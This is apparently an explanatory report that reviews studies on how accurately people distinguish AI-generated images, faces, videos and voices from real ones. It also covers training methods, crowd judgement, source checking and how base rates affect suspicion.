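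*Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a blind survey in which 250 materials scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, with an accuracy of 40–51%. Automatic detectors are not yet a dependable substitute. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, found that three free ones were unreliable and gave very different answers.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose that journals stop relying on how figures look. Authors would have to submit the original, uncropped images with the manuscript, and staff would check the data that cameras and instruments store in the files. Peer reviewers would look for biological mistakes, such as a protein band at the wrong weight or a tumour growing faster than tumours can. This uses their expertise better than hunting for odd pixels, and resembles the reasoning of the volunteer who rejected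 the picture of burnt toast. Looking for biological mistakes will not catch a careful fraudster, who would make sure the forged result was biologically plausible.

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain*, asked for raw data in 41 of the 180 manuscripts he had handled since early 2017. Authors withdrew 21 of them, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data they sent was inadequate, according to Horizons' *Non-reproducible because of missing data*. The 40 papers were not necessarily fraudulent, since some authors may have kept poor records or preferred a less demanding journal. Miyakawa also chose which manuscripts to query, so they may not be typical. Still, his results show that asking for originals stops many papers that would otherwise have gone to review, including some honest ones.

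Raw files also don't guarantee that a result is true. A generator might produce a convincing uncropped image, although matching it to an instrument's records and a laboratory notebook would be harder. A genuine measurement can also give a false result if someone submits the wrong samples. Hwang's DNA tests were supposed to compare each donor with the stem cells made from that donor, but according to Science Chronicle (2015), he sent the laboratory two samples from the donor, so the profiles matched.

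## Experiments on how well people spot fakes

Only 24 peer reviewers judged the altered western blots, and Tan and colleagues' volunteers saw only the kinds of picture that people submit in disputes. Other researchers have tested people on ordinary photographs, faces, videos and voices, and the largest experiments collected hundreds of thousands of answers. Accuracy ranged from worse than guessing to about 85%, mostly because the experiments used very different fakes.

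### Edited photographs before generative AI

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, tested people on photographs altered by hand, for example by adding or removing an object or changing a shadow. People caught about 60% of the altered photographs. When asked to locate the change, they chose the right area about 45% of the time. They did better when an edit changed more pixels, so a small change to an important detail was hard to catch.

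This result is now historical, because editing each picture in 2017 took skill and time. But the gap between noticing that a picture is altered and locating the change still matters, because a viewer who feels that a picture is wrong but can't say where gives an editor or a judge little to check.

### What the meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, to estimate average performance. Its figures are for overall accuracy, not hit rates.

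| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

The confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 50%, which is chance performance, so the data are consistent with people having, on average, no ability to detect fakes. An average of 60% would fit the overall result just as well. The preprint of the analysis was titled *As good as chance*, which is a stronger claim than the intervals support. The published version has a more neutral title.

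The audio figure is the highest but the least informative. It rests on eight results, and its interval runs from well below chance to more than 80% correct. Testing more people in the same way would not narrow these intervals much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between experiments. Participants shown crude face swaps in one experiment score very differently from participants shown a new generator's best output in another.

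In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% accuracy, significantly above chance. People judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Accuracy was 62.2% in experiments that tested ways to improve detection.

The two analyses gave similar estimates, 56.1% for faces and 53.2% for images, although only one found that people did better than chance. Both estimates fall well within Diel and colleagues' interval for images. Either figure means that a person gets a few more answers right out of a hundred than by guessing. Stockner and colleagues advise caution about how much their result matters in practice.

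*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, reviews studies published up to December 2023 and emphasizes how much their results vary. Performance differed with people's cognitive ability, how analytically they thought, whether they knew the person in the video, and the quality of the deepfake. An average over such studies therefore depends heavily on which fakes and participants the researchers chose.

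### The large image tests

In August 2024, about 12,500 people around the world played Microsoft's Real or Not Quiz, in which they judged 15 images one at a time. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 of their answers in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* The images came from a pool of 350 genuine photographs and about 700 AI-generated images. The team included both easy and difficult AI-generated images to show what people were likely to encounter.

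The often-quoted 62% is overall accuracy. The hit rate was 63% (players identified 121,735 of the 193,779 AI images they saw). Roca and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, but their rounded totals imply that players called about 40% of the genuine photographs fake. About two thirds of the images that players saw were AI-generated, so answering "AI" every time would have beaten the average player by about five points. The 62% is still better than tossing a coin, which would have scored 50% on any mixture.

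Players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. The three images they got wrong most often were all genuine photographs from the US National Archives. One of them, of American troops in Afghanistan, had unusual light and colours, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. Only 12.6% of players recognised it as real.

The Northwestern University experiment was larger and its participants did better. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website between February and August 2024. For the main phase they made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 that did not look fake at first glance, and mixed them with 149 genuine photographs. The hit rate was 76% and the false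 alarm rate was 26%, which would give 75% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and fake images.

Among people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right, which someone guessing would do only about 1% of the time. The site told people the correct answer after each image, so some may have been learning as they went.

Kamali and colleagues measured three things that affected the scores:

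- **Viewing time.** After the first five images, the site chose at random how long each picture stayed on the screen. At one second people caught 72% of the fakes, at five seconds 77% and at twenty seconds 82%. One fake fooled most people at a glance, when only 27% caught it, but 70% caught it when they had twenty seconds.
- **Scene complexity.** People caught 72.7% of AI-made portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures and 76.2% of posed groups. A portrait gives a generator less to get wrong, because it shows one person in a simple pose against a blurred background. The pattern is weak, though. Candid group scenes were the most complex kind, and people caught only 73.4% of those.
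- **Curation.** The team took 39 of its chosen images and ran the same prompts again, without selecting the best results. The image that a person had picked was harder to detect than 84% of the new ones.

Tan and colleagues found that slower answers were less accurate, but this does not contradict the viewing-time result, because their volunteers chose how long to look. The Northwestern site assigned viewing times at random, so it gives much better evidence that looking for longer helps.

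The two large tests also differ on portraits, which were among the easier images to judge in the Microsoft quiz and among the harder ones in the Northwestern test. Microsoft compared pictures of people with landscapes and objects, while the Northwestern pictures all contained people and varied in how much else they showed. Viewers know faces well, so they notice errors in a face more easily than slightly wrong trees in a landscape.

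Both experiments used generators that are now old. Das's 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reported that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. Das describes these figures as the share of AI images that people identified, so they are hit rates, and whether 54% is close to chance depends on the false alarm rate. On a test with equal numbers of real and AI images, a 54% hit rate would mean 64% accuracy with the Northwestern false alarm rate of 26%, and 57% with the Microsoft rate of about 40%. Either way, a fall of 17 points in a few years of model releases is large.

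Smaller tests also found people close to chance on difficult images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged genuine photographs and carefully chosen Midjourney images with an overall accuracy of 54%. They took 7.3 seconds per image on average and improved little when they tried again. *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, by the survey company Conjointly, reported that the share of AI images people correctly called fake fell from 56% to 48% between its two surveys, while the share of genuine photographs they called fake rose from 43% to 49%. A commercial survey is weaker evidence than the academic experiments, but this one gives both rates.

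### Portraits, videos and voices

People did well in at least one recent test. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested 1,664 adults between August 2025 and January 2026 on portraits made with two systems available in July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Each system was given a genuine photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and then made a portrait from that prompt. Each participant saw ten genuine and ten AI-made portraits. Overall accuracy averaged 85.2%, and half of the participants scored 90% or better.

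People using phones caught 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.3% of the Imagen 3 ones. Their overall score implies that they mistook about 15% of the real images for fakes. People using computers scored almost four percentage points higher overall. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 points a year on phones, so the fitted line puts a 60-year-old about 18 points below a 30-year-old.

The table puts the tests that allow both rates on the same footing, using the formula for a balanced test.

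| Test | Fakes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed images, six generators and older fake faces | 63% | About 40% | About 61% |
| Kamali and colleagues | Selected images of people, 2024 | 76% | 26% | 75% |
| Conjointly, earlier survey | Mixed images | 56% | 43% | 56.5% |
| Conjointly, 2024 survey | Images from FLUX.1 | 48% | 49% | 49.5% |
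| Kim and Kim, phone users | Portraits, July 2025 | 84% | About 15% | About 85% |

The most recent fakes in the table were the easiest to catch, which seems to contradict the fall Epoch AI reported. Kim and Kim don't claim that people have improved. Their participants chose to take part through online communities and social media, and practised on four portraits with the answers provided. Many also relied on a "painting-like" look or skin texture, which suggests the portraits still had a recognisable style.

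A study from two Australian universities tested 125 people, 36 of them "super-recognisers" with an exceptional memory for faces, on faces from the most advanced face generators. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), such faces are no longer easy to detect. Amy Dawel, a psychologist on the project, said that experience with popular tools such as ChatGPT gives people "a false sense of confidence" because the most advanced face generators are more realistic. Kim and Kim tested the popular tools, so their result is reassuring about the images that ordinary users produce, but it is much weaker evidence about images from the tools a determined faker could use.

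People have done best against detection software on video. In the 2026 paper *Is this real?*, people were at chance on faces, where detection algorithms did well, but they outperformed the algorithms on videos. Kamali and colleagues, discussing earlier research, suggest that people may be good at spotting video deepfakes partly because human vision is specialised for the way faces move. A still portrait doesn't show that movement.

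People's advantage with video may not last. In the test by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, people did worse than chance on video. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that people were better at telling real speeches from fake ones when they could see and hear them than when they had only a transcript. But deepfakes with a computer-generated voice were harder to detect than the same ones voiced by an actor. Better synthetic speech can therefore weaken one of the cues that made video easier to judge.

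Cloned voices often fool people who have only the audio to judge by. Barrington and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played people recordings of less than 20 seconds. Listeners took a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly called a voice AI-generated about 60% of the time. Someone who answers a phone call that appears to come from a relative faces the first task, judging whose voice it is, usually without being told that the voice might be fake.

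### Why people miss fakes

In several experiments, people tended to answer "real". Kim and Kim describe a 2022 study of deepfake videos in which people judged genuine videos more accurately than fake ones and leaned towards "real". Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on genuine faces across their 36 studies. The habit makes sense outside the laboratory, where a person who doubted every picture would be wrong most of the time, but in a test where half the items are fake, it leads people to miss many of the fakes.

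People don't always lean toward judging images genuine. In the Microsoft quiz, they flagged about 40% of the genuine photographs as fake. On the Northwestern site, they began by calling 63% of images fake, though this fell after a few images. The site showed more AI images than genuine ones for part of the experiment, which may partly explain the high figure. A quiz about AI images may also make people suspicious at the start, so the lean seems to depend on the situation as much as on the person.

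AI-made faces can also look more typical than real ones. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed people photographs of real White people alongside White faces made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator. Participants judged about 66% of the AI faces to be human, but only about 51% of the real ones, so they did worse than if they had guessed. The AI faces were more average in their proportions, more familiar-looking and less memorable, and participants took these qualities as signs of a real person.

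People noticed that generated faces looked more average than real ones, but they took this as a sign that the generated faces were real. A generator learns from a large collection of photographs and tends to produce faces near the middle of it, whereas real people have crooked noses and odd ears. The effect did not appear for non-White faces, probably because the generator had learned mostly from photographs of White people. Kamali and colleagues also cite research in which people rated GAN faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

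People's confidence is often a poor guide to how well they spot fakes. In a 2025 poll of 1,509 US adults, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI had made something, according to Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*. Davenport (2025), announcing another Conjointly survey, reported that 301 US adults performed at chance on images, although many were confident. Miller and colleagues found that the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident. Even the super-recognisers in the Australian study had only a modest advantage, and they scored far below their usual level on real faces.

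The evidence on whether confidence predicts accuracy is mixed, however. Kim and Kim found that participants who rated themselves as better at detection did score higher, with a correlation of about 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. In Tan and colleagues' test, confident answers were also more often right. Easy fakes may explain both results. When a fake has no visible faults, viewers can base their confidence only on their experience of earlier, easier fakes.

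That experience goes out of date because the useful cues vanish as generators change. Diffusion models leave different faults from the older GANs, and Kim and Kim note that cues from one may not carry over to the other. An expert told CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. The reporter scored 3 out of 12 on a detection quiz before learning what to look for. Someone guessing would score 3 or lower about one time in fourteen, so the result may be bad luck, but out-of-date cues can also push a person below chance.

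The comments on the Northwestern site show that people often looked for the wrong faults. About 61% of the comments mentioned anatomy, such as hands, teeth or skin. The researchers examined the 218 harder images themselves and found that the most common fault was an object that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Such faults appeared in 58.7% of those images, but only 21% of the comments mentioned them.

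The Microsoft results suggest that people also learn a generator's style. Players did better on images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which often have a polished, studio look that the public has seen many times. They caught fewer than half of the GAN faces, although GANs are the older technology, because those faces look like amateur snapshots. The polished style comes from how companies train their models, and a user can often avoid it by asking for an amateur photograph, which can then fool viewers who have learned to recognise that style.

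Players also caught fewer than half of the inpaintings. Inpainting uses AI to replace one object in a genuine photograph in response to a typed request, so most of the pixels are real and the light, people and setting may all be correct. As in the 2017 study, where an editor made the changes by hand, the viewer has to find a small change in an otherwise genuine picture.

Trying harder to spot fakes doesn't seem to be enough. In a 2021 experiment that Kim and Kim describe, neither making people more aware of deepfakes nor offering them money made them better at spotting them. Somoray and colleagues found that attempts to help people had mixed results. Some training does work, including in a 2026 study of intelligence analysts by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues.

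### How quizzes differ from scrolling

Participants in these experiments are told that some of the pictures are fake and that they must decide which. This warning probably raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. People looking at pictures for entertainment or news get no such warning and may never wonder whether a picture is fake, so the experiments are likely to overstate how many fakes people catch in daily life.

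Most quizzes let people look for as long as they like, but people also do worse when they have less time. On the Northwestern site, people did no better than chance on 17% of the AI images with unlimited time, and on 43% with one second. In Kim and Kim's test, people using computers did better than people using phones, and much scrolling happens on phones.

The people who take quizzes are not typical either. The Northwestern, Microsoft and Kim and Kim tests all relied on volunteers who found a game online and were probably more interested in AI than average. The Northwestern site also gave the correct answer after every image, which no social network does. Both should raise the scores. Researchers also need months to collect and publish their results, and Roca and colleagues already thought that their 2024 figures overstated how well people could do against newer generators.

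In some ways, fakes are easier to spot outside a quiz, where viewers can often use the caption, account name and replies to see that something is wrong. Anyone who knows that a politician was in another country that day can reject a picture that looks perfect. But these viewers are relying on context or prior knowledge rather than visible flaws, and context can mislead as easily as it helps, since a faker writes the caption too.

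The choice of fakes can also make a quiz harder than a feed. The Northwestern team kept only its more convincing images, and for the main analysis it dropped 68 fakes that more than 90% of people had caught, which lowered the hit rate. A feed contains plenty of careless AI images that viewers recognise at once. But a person who wants to fool others will also generate many versions and post the best one, so a test with carefully chosen images is more realistic for deliberate deception.

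The base rate, meaning the share of images that are fake, affects how often a call of "fake" is right. Suppose people in daily life caught 76% of fakes and wrongly flagged 26% of genuine photographs, as they did on the Northwestern site. If half of the images were fake, about three quarters of their "fake" calls would be right. If one image in ten were fake, they would flag 76 fakes and 234 genuine photographs out of every 1,000 images, so only about a quarter of their "fake" calls would be right. People might flag fewer images when fakes are rarer, which would reduce the problem. But in the political speech experiments by Groh and colleagues, changing the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real from fake.

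## Experiments on training, crowds and checking the source

Neither warnings nor money made people better at spotting deepfakes, so researchers have tried more specific approaches. Some teach viewers what to look for, while others pick out people with unusual ability or pool the judgements of many. Another approach is to teach people to find out where a picture came from instead of examining it.

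### Teaching people to look for glitches

Most training shows people the mistakes that generators make. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute lesson of this kind in experiments with 664 adults. Trainees saw six AI-made faces with the fault pointed out in each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the skin oddly. They then practised on ten faces, with feedback after each. The test used 80 photographs from Flickr and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, a GAN from 2021.

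Among people with typical face recognition, those without training caught 31% of the fakes and those with training caught 51%. The untrained group's sensitivity, d′, was −0.49, meaning that they judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. Training removed that tendency, but the trained group's d′ was only −0.07, no different from guessing. The sensitivity and criterion scores together imply that trained viewers also called about half of the real faces fake.

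Gray and colleagues compared separate groups of trained and untrained viewers, so practice on the test can't explain the difference between them, though the groups may have differed in other ways. Trained viewers also spent about 3.0 seconds on each face instead of 1.6, and some of their advantage may come from slowing down.

### Teaching people to use their overall impression

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried a different kind of training with faces from the same generator. It used the averageness of GAN faces, which misleads untrained viewers. In the training, 45 volunteers rated about 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They knew which faces were AI-made, but had to work out for themselves how the six qualities differed between those faces and the real ones.

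Before and after the training, the volunteers saw three new faces at a time and picked the AI-made one. According to Dawel, Mah and colleagues' *People can learn to spot AI faces*, accuracy rose from 40%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. Every volunteer improved, and several came close to 100%. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then got similar results with new participants. The training worked as well online as in person. The laboratory's director, Jim Tanaka, described the gain as "nearly 30 per cent" in MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, which is much less than a doubling but may refer to a different measure.

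Nobody has compared the two lessons directly, but d′ allows a rough comparison. The last column converts each d′ into the accuracy an unbiased viewer would reach on a balanced test. The d′ values for Dawel and colleagues are estimated from scores on the three-face test.

| Viewers | Lesson | d′ untrained | d′ trained | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers, Gray and colleagues | Glitches, 5 minutes | −0.49 | −0.07 | 40% → 49% |
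| Super-recognisers, Gray and colleagues | Glitches, 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0.74 | 50% → 64% |
| Volunteers, Dawel and colleagues | Six qualities, about an hour | About 0.24 | About 1.65 | 55% → 80% |

The longer lesson may explain part of the gap. The choice of clue probably matters too, because a lesson about glitches helps only with faces that have them, while most GAN faces tend towards the average. Dawel also pointed out in Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that "fraudsters may avoid using pictures with obvious flaws anyway".

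Researchers at the University of Southampton developed DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute lesson that tells people which qualities to use and which to ignore, such as smooth skin and smiling, and then lets them practise on examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people and faces from StyleGAN2, an older version of the generator. People scored below chance without the lesson and above chance after it. Those who took a shortened version were still above chance 20 days later. Computer models that used the same cues reached 94%, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), so the faces contained more information than the trainees could use.

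### Whether the gains carry over

All of these lessons used StyleGAN faces, and Dawel and colleagues say they have no evidence yet that their method works for other generators. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on newer tools in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They tested 524 people, who each watched a short video and answered practice questions. A general lesson covered five generators, and a specific lesson covered only the one whose faces the person would judge. The lessons dealt with local faults, such as mismatched earrings, and with the overly polished look of many newer images. The table gives accuracy on single faces before and after the lesson.

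| Generator | General lesson | Specific lesson |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson helped most with the oldest generator and made almost no difference with GPT-5. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 it made people's judgments worse, mainly because they started calling more real photographs fake. The specific lesson worked much better on the two newest generators, but someone looking at a stranger's profile picture does not know whether it is fake or which generator might have made it. The specific lesson would be more useful to a moderator who keeps seeing fakes from the same tool.

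These results also show how much accuracy depends on which pictures the researchers choose. Untrained people scored about 65% on StyleGAN3 faces here, while Gray and colleagues' untrained viewers did worse than chance on faces from the same generator. One likely reason is that Gray and colleagues left out faces with glasses or hats. Guo and colleagues found that in more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces with glasses, the two sides of the glasses didn't match. A faker can avoid that clue by choosing a face without glasses.

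The skill seems to last. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months, without showing them the lesson again, and found no significant drop in accuracy for any generator. Most of the retest images came from the earlier test, but people did about as well on new ones. The 182 who did not come back may have remembered less. The skill also becomes less useful once generators stop making the faults found in 2025 images, and the experiment did not include images from later tools such as ChatGPT Images 2.0.

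There is less evidence on subjects other than faces. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk illustrated with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The analysts judged 40 images before the talk and 40 after it. Half saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not produce the result. Accuracy rose from 72% to about 82%, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. The share of real photographs they got wrong fell by 14 points, while the share of fakes they caught rose by only 4, which could be chance. Lessons on face portraits have often had the opposite effect. Kamali and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which people became nearly 20 points better at judging GAN faces and 5 points worse at judging real ones.

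Almost all of the analysts' gain came from portraits, where accuracy rose by about 40 points. Accuracy fell slightly on full-body pictures and posed groups, by amounts that chance could explain. So the experiment gives little reason to think such a talk helps with the crowded scenes in many news pictures. The test images also came from the same three generators as the examples in the talk, and nobody retested the analysts later. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on a much larger sample of 1,200 Americans and found gains of up to 13 points with no loss of trust in real images.

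For some recent video, training would have very little to build on. In a test described in *DF26* (2026), participants labelled as fake 25.2% of the clips from one version of the generator LTX 2.3 and 24.0% of the genuine videos, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The clips may still contain a visible clue, since Dawel and colleagues' volunteers were also close to guessing until they learned which qualities mattered, but someone would have to find that clue before it could be taught.

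### Choosing better viewers

Gray and colleagues chose their super-recognisers by requiring scores at least two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, on each of three or more face-recognition tests. Without training they caught 41% of the fakes, compared with 31% for typical viewers, but their d′ was close to zero, so even they were guessing. After the five-minute lesson they caught 64%. They called real faces fake about as often as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

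The lesson about glitches helped both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues take this to mean that super-recognisers had been relying on something other than glitches. Other research they cite suggests that super-recognisers are less easily misled by a face that seems familiar.

In the Australian study that ANU describes, researchers removed faces with obvious flaws before the test, and super-recognisers had only a modest advantage. The ordinary participants scored slightly above chance, and some beat some of the super-recognisers. ANU concluded in February 2026 that the skill was probably not easy to train. Five months later Dawel, who worked on that study, reported the successful training experiment. Her 45 volunteers also did much better than Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers, which suggests that the right practice matters more than talent, although the comparison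 is between two separate experiments.

A talent for recognising faces may not help people spot other kinds of fake. Gray and colleagues mention an experiment with deepfake videos in which super-recognisers did no better than anyone else. Similarly, Elisabeth Bik's skill at matching duplicated images does not show that she could judge a single portrait. Gifted viewers could still help an organisation that checks identities online, but few people who receive a suspicious picture will have one to ask.

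### Pooling judgements on a Reddit forum

Asking many ordinary people is easier than finding one with a gift for spotting fakes. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members decide together whether pictures, videos and sound clips are real or AI-made. Some people post an item because they are unsure about it, while others know the answer and post it as a challenge. After 12 hours, a program publishes an estimate of which way the comments lean, and it also asks the challenger for the correct answer and publishes that. Elmas could therefore compare the forum's view with the correct answer for 285 posts, 119 AI-made and 166 genuine.

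The forum judged 72.3% of them correctly. It caught 80% of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 33% of the genuine ones, which would give about 73% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each. That is close to the 75% scored by visitors to the Northwestern site, who worked alone on different images. The forum's task may have been harder, because people who post a challenge are likely to pick something they expect to fool others. But only 37% of challengers supplied an answer, and those challengers may not be typical.

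Pooling should help a lot if people make their mistakes independently. Elmas found that individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. If five such people voted independently, the majority would be right about 78% of the time, and a larger group would do better. The forum did worse than this even though its posts averaged about 36 comments, so many members must have been making the same mistakes. Members can read earlier comments before writing their own, and a genuine photograph with strange lighting can mislead most of them. Laboratory evidence on pooling is mixed. Gray and colleagues cite one experiment in which combining answers improved the detection of AI faces and another in which it gave typical viewers no advantage.

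Pooling members' judgments seemed to work better when more of them gave reasons. The majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts with at least four reasoned comments, but on 45% of the 20 posts with three. These samples are too small to rely on. Over the year, the forum caught more of the AI-made items but also flagged more of the genuine ones, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

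Elmas also used AI models to sort 10,745 comments by the kinds of reasons they gave. A comment could fall into more than one category. About 70% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a hand, a shadow or a voice. The plausibility of the scene came up in 21%, for example when a writer asked why nobody else had filmed an event that would have been major news. Only 4.4% drew on the writer's expertise, such as a nurse's knowledge of vital signs. In 3.9%, the writer had checked where the item came from, for instance by using a reverse image search to find other copies of a picture online.

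Commenters who relied on expertise or a source check were more likely to say that an item was real. Of those who had checked the source, 32% concluded that the item was AI-made, compared with 53% of all commenters. The forum's most common mistake was to reject genuine items, and knowing how horses move or finding a photographer's original post can show that an odd-looking picture is real.

Source checks appeared in 20.6% of the program's 821 summaries of whole discussions, about five times their share of single comments. Elmas sees this as a sign that groups pick out the strongest evidence. Part of the increase is expected because a discussion contains several comments. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of mentioning a source, a discussion with six comments has a 21% chance of containing at least one mention. But visible details were no more common in the summaries than in the comments, so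 source checks seem to have carried extra weight. The forum also forbids people to reveal the answer to a challenge, which probably discouraged members from posting links. One member who finds the original can settle the question for everybody, but Elmas warns that a confident, wrong claim about the source could also mislead everybody.

### Checking the source

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out who stands behind it, instead of studying the page. Someone who sees a picture of a collapsed bridge would look up the account that posted it and search for reports from the local newspaper or the bridge's operator. They might also run a reverse image search for older copies, as verification desks do. A more realistic fake does not make any of these steps harder, which is a big advantage over training people to spot fakes by eye.

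The evidence that teaching people to check sources protects them is weaker than the case for checking itself. Kamali and colleagues summarise a controlled trial by Guess and colleagues (2020) of Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News". They group the tips with programmes that teach people to check sources, investigate web addresses and read across sites. In the United States, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream news from false news by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last, and the tips did not work at all among people who used little social media. The trial tested general advice, so it is only indirect evidence about lateral reading, and it measured judgements of news, not pictures.

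Kamali and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. A likely reason is that searching for the story's own wording brings up other pages that repeat it. Someone reading laterally has to judge which results to trust, which can be as hard as judging the picture.

Lateral reading still depends partly on individual judgement, since a person must decide to check, choose what to search for and recognise a reliable answer. But the answer comes from other people's work. People could see what had changed in the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong without being skilled at spotting fakes, but they needed the earlier version to be public and had to know to look for it.

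When the fake picture of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster appeared, there was no reliable source to check it against. A reverse image search would probably have found no earlier copy, but the same would be true of a genuine photograph taken a few minutes before. Network Rail, the obvious authority to consult, did not know whether the picture was genuine until it had inspected the bridge.

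## What general suspicion does to real images

Network Rail could send someone to check whether the Carlisle Bridge was damaged. People who see a doubtful picture on a phone rarely have that option, and they are often advised to be suspicious of everything they see online. This advice is easy to give and doesn't go out of date when generators improve. Its effect on genuine pictures depends on how well viewers can tell real from fake, and on how many of the pictures are fake.

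### Flags when fakes are rare

In a set of 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, a viewer who is right 54% of the time on both fake and genuine images would flag 27 fakes and 437 genuine images. The 54% is Epoch AI's figure for the share of images from recent generators that people identified, and applying it to genuine images is an assumption. Only about 6% of the viewer's flags would be correct. Since 5% of the images are fake to begin with, a flag adds almost no information. The viewer would also make 460 mistakes in all, while someone who believed every image would make 50.

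A viewer who is right 80% of the time flags 40 fakes and 190 genuine images, and about 17% of the flags are correct. At 95%, which untrained people rarely reach in experiments, the viewer flags 47.5 of each on average, so half the flags are still wrong. If b is the share of images that are fake, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F].

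When a viewer is equally accurate on real and fabricated images, most of the images they flag are fabricated only if their accuracy is higher than the share of images that are real. The table applies the formula to other mixtures.

| Viewer's accuracy | 5% of images fake | 20% fake | 50% fake | 90% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 6% | 23% | 54% | 91% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% | 80% | 97% |
| 95% | 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

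When fakes are common, most flags are correct, even those from a viewer who can barely tell fakes from real images. But in the last column, flagging every image without looking would be right 90% of the time, and the weakest viewer's flags are only about one percentage point more accurate than that.

It is hard to know which column describes daily life. An article from UC Davis cites a 2025 estimate that AI generated 52% of the articles posted online, and another that 74% of 900,000 new web pages contained AI-generated content. Neither figure can be used as b, because both count any use of AI, most of which isn't meant to deceive, and the first covers articles, not pictures.

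### Suspicion as a lower bar for "fake"

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) to judgements of true and false information. Advice to be more suspicious moves the criterion, making people readier to answer "fake" without giving them any new way to recognise fakes.

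The 54% viewer has a d′ of about 0.2. Suppose she takes the advice and starts catching 70% of the fakes. If she is no better at telling fakes from genuine images, she will also flag about 63% of the genuine ones. Out of the 1,000 images, she catches eight more fakes (35 instead of 27) but wrongly rejects about 160 more genuine images (about 595 instead of 437).

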